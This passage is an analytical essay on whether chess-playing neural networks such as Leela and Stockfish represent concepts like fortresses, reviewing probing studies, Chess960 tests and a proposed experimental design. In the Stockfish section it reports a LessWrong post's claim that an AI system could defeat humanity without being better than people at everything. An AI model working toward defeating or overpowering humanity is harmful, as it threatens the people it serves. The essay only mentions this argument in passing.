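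These results are good evidence that Leela's network does more than match surface patterns, so a network can contain a fairly general procedure and still have blind spots. But they reveal little about the blind spots, because the network solved every puzzle studied. The method involves looking for the correct continuation, and when the network fails, nobody knows which of many wrong continuations to look for. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. In 83% of the puzzles, Black's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the others. Looking three half-moves ahead would also not help in a fortress.

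### What probes can miss

Pálsson and Björnsson's two papers suggest that a probe for "this position is blocked" could detect the concept in an engine that lacks it, or miss it in an engine that has it.

In the 2023 paper, probes found little sign of the old formula's version of king safety in Stockfish's network, although the network evaluated attacks on the king better than the formula did. It had apparently learned a different way to do this. A poor probe result can therefore mean that the researchers' definition of a concept doesn't match what the network learned.

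The result was clearer for the "winnable" feature, which probes predicted more than four times as accurately from the network's first layer as from its raw input. The network had learned something about advantages that are hard to convert into wins, at least in ordinary positions, but engines with networks of this kind still misjudged fortresses. This is consistent with Stockfish having part of the concept.

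The 2024 paper shows that a successful probe doesn't establish how much a network uses a concept it represents. Probes detected a pair of bishops and a pair of knights about equally well, but hiding the bishop pair in training lowered the network's Elo rating about twice as much as hiding the knight pair. Pálsson and Björnsson got a better indication of a concept's importance by probing two networks, one trained normally and one trained without examples of the concept. The difference in probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with the Elo loss, compared with 0.73 for the normal network's accuracy alone. Both correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only six concepts, and the usual 95% intervals are about 0.43 to 0.99 and −0.20 to 0.97.

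They also showed that a simple probe can miss information that is present. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe on those numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt board showed that the information was still there. A more complex probe did better.

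### Two studies of unfamiliar boards

If rarity alone explained blind spots, networks should have trouble applying any rule on a strange enough board. Two studies from 2025 offer mixed evidence on whether they do. Both concern transformers with 270 million parameters that choose moves without searching, a design from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The transformers' training data came from 10 million games that Stockfish 16 had evaluated.

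In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed Ruoss and colleagues' network for six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre. They trained the probes on ordinary positions and tested them on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. In the abstract, they report that recognition of the concepts dropped by 10 to 20%. In the paper's table, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. They conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding.

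However, the drop is in the accuracy of the probes. A probe trained on ordinary positions may have learned to use features that happen to accompany a concept there, and it would then fail on Chess960 even if the network represented the concept well. Training new probes on Chess960 positions didn't clearly help. For knights on strong outposts, the best method reached 72.5%, compared with 72.4% for probes trained on ordinary chess. This somewhat supports the researchers' interpretation, but 40 examples of each concept is very little data for a probe, and Pálsson and Björnsson used a million positions.

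Lomasov and colleagues also report that accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the later layers, which they describe as increasingly alien. But the compression experiment suggests that a simple probe can fail to detect information that the network still carries. The later layers also have to produce a move, and may be able to do so without a separate record of the reasons for it.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, looked at the moves themselves. They took the same collection of games and removed all positions in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then trained their own network on the remaining positions. They did not restrict it to legal moves, so it had to learn the rules.

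| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed combinations of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| White has 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights, Black only a king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

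The network applied the rules of movement to boards unlike any in its training data. In the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were four that exposed its own king by moving a pinned piece. It made no such mistake in the other 338 puzzles that contained a pinned piece. So a network can still apply a learned rule in unfamiliar positions, which strengthens the reply to the rarity objection.

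The network's choice of moves got much worse, although the last column exaggerates the decline. A starting position has many good moves, and in Chess960 the network's choice was among Stockfish's ten best 89% of the time. In the last row, White is so far ahead that many moves outside Stockfish's top ten probably win too.

The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of knowledge. Every training example shows a legal move, so the network gets constant practice in how the pieces move. Ideas such as a strong outpost matter only sometimes and compete with other considerations. A network could easily learn a general rule for how the pieces move and a looser collection of patterns for ideas like outposts. In that case, "it understands chess" and "it is a bag of heuristics" would each describe only part of the network.

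### People make these mistakes too

Petrosian was wrong to take Hazai's queen, and Illescas believed in a fortress that didn't exist, but both certainly understood what a fortress was. An engine's mistakes therefore shouldn't be enough to prove that it lacks the concept.

Mészáros and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that people also depend on familiar positions. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, their network finished third of six in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played against people and other programs, it was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that human players also lose strength in Chess960 because they rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns. But the two ratings come from different groups of players, and the network ranked above 43% of players in Chess960 compared with 48.5%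 in ordinary chess.

The strongest reply is that a good player who misses a fortress in advance can usually recognise it once it is on the board, or after someone points it out, whereas Rybka's score for the finished Petrosian–Hazai fortress hardly changed with deeper search. The same test can apply to people and engines. If an error disappears with a little more time or a hint, the player probably had the rule and failed to apply it. An error that persists despite both is better evidence that the rule is missing.

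### A dispute over Stockfish

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, started a short exchange about how much fortress errors matter. Its example is a closed position that Stockfish evaluates as winning for White, although White's extra rooks can't achieve anything. The post's larger point is that an AI system could defeat humanity without being better than people at everything, just as Stockfish beats every human despite weaknesses that a beginner can recognise.

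One commenter replied that Stockfish's developers haven't focused on fortresses because detecting them adds too little strength to justify the complexity. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to build a slightly weaker version without the fault. The author agreed that it could probably be fixed, but saw a deeper flaw in the way the engine evaluates positions piece by piece, while people consider the whole position.

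The post and the commenter disagree about how hard anyone has tried to fix the problem. According to the post, Stockfish's thousands of contributors have almost certainly worked on it, because it also comes up in real games. The errors would be good evidence of a deep limitation if the contributors had tried hard and failed, but would be better evidence of the developers' priorities if they had mostly left the problem alone because it loses few points. The commenter's view that they have not tried hard is more convincing, because it fits both the project's testing method and the existence of Crystal, a somewhat weaker derivative built with fortresses in mind.

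A weak incentive doesn't refute the author's claim about piecemeal evaluation, but the author's other example doesn't support it. It concerns composed studies hundreds of moves long, which people can solve because every move is forced, while engines spend their search on the side lines. That would be a problem with search rather than evaluation. The author also says that Leela does no better on such positions, which is hard to accept as a general claim because Leela has built fortresses against Stockfish.

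### Telling an absent concept from an unused one

A good test would start with several families of blocked positions, pairing each position with a nearly identical one that has a single way in. Researchers could train a probe on some families to tell blocked positions from open ones, then test it on the others. They would also need to compare the engine's scores within each pair and check whether retraining only the network's last layer corrects them.

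| Result in families left out of training | Rule absent | Rule present but not applied | Rule applied but given too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe separates blocked and open boards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Engine scores the two boards differently | No | No | Yes, but by too little |
| Retraining the last layer corrects the scores | No | Yes | Yes |

The probe needs a control because a powerful probe could compute the answer from the positions of the pieces, even if the network never had. Running the same probe on the raw board and on a network with random weights would show how much the probe can compute by itself. A failed probe would be weaker evidence than a successful one, since the network might store the information in a form that the probe can't detect.

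Activation patching could then show whether the information affects the score. Researchers would copy the relevant internal values from the blocked board into the network's run on the open board. If the predicted result moved towards a draw, the network would be using the information. If the probe worked but patching had no effect, the concept would probably be present but unused. A test of this kind indicated that Leela Zero's network uses its ladder signal.

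Researchers could also check this with Pálsson and Björnsson's retraining method, by training two copies of a network on the same data but removing every fortress from one copy's data. If both copies then gave the same scores as each other to fortresses and their twins, the copy with the full data had learned nothing useful about them from it. If that copy did even slightly better, it would have learned part of the rule, and might learn the rest from training on more fortresses.
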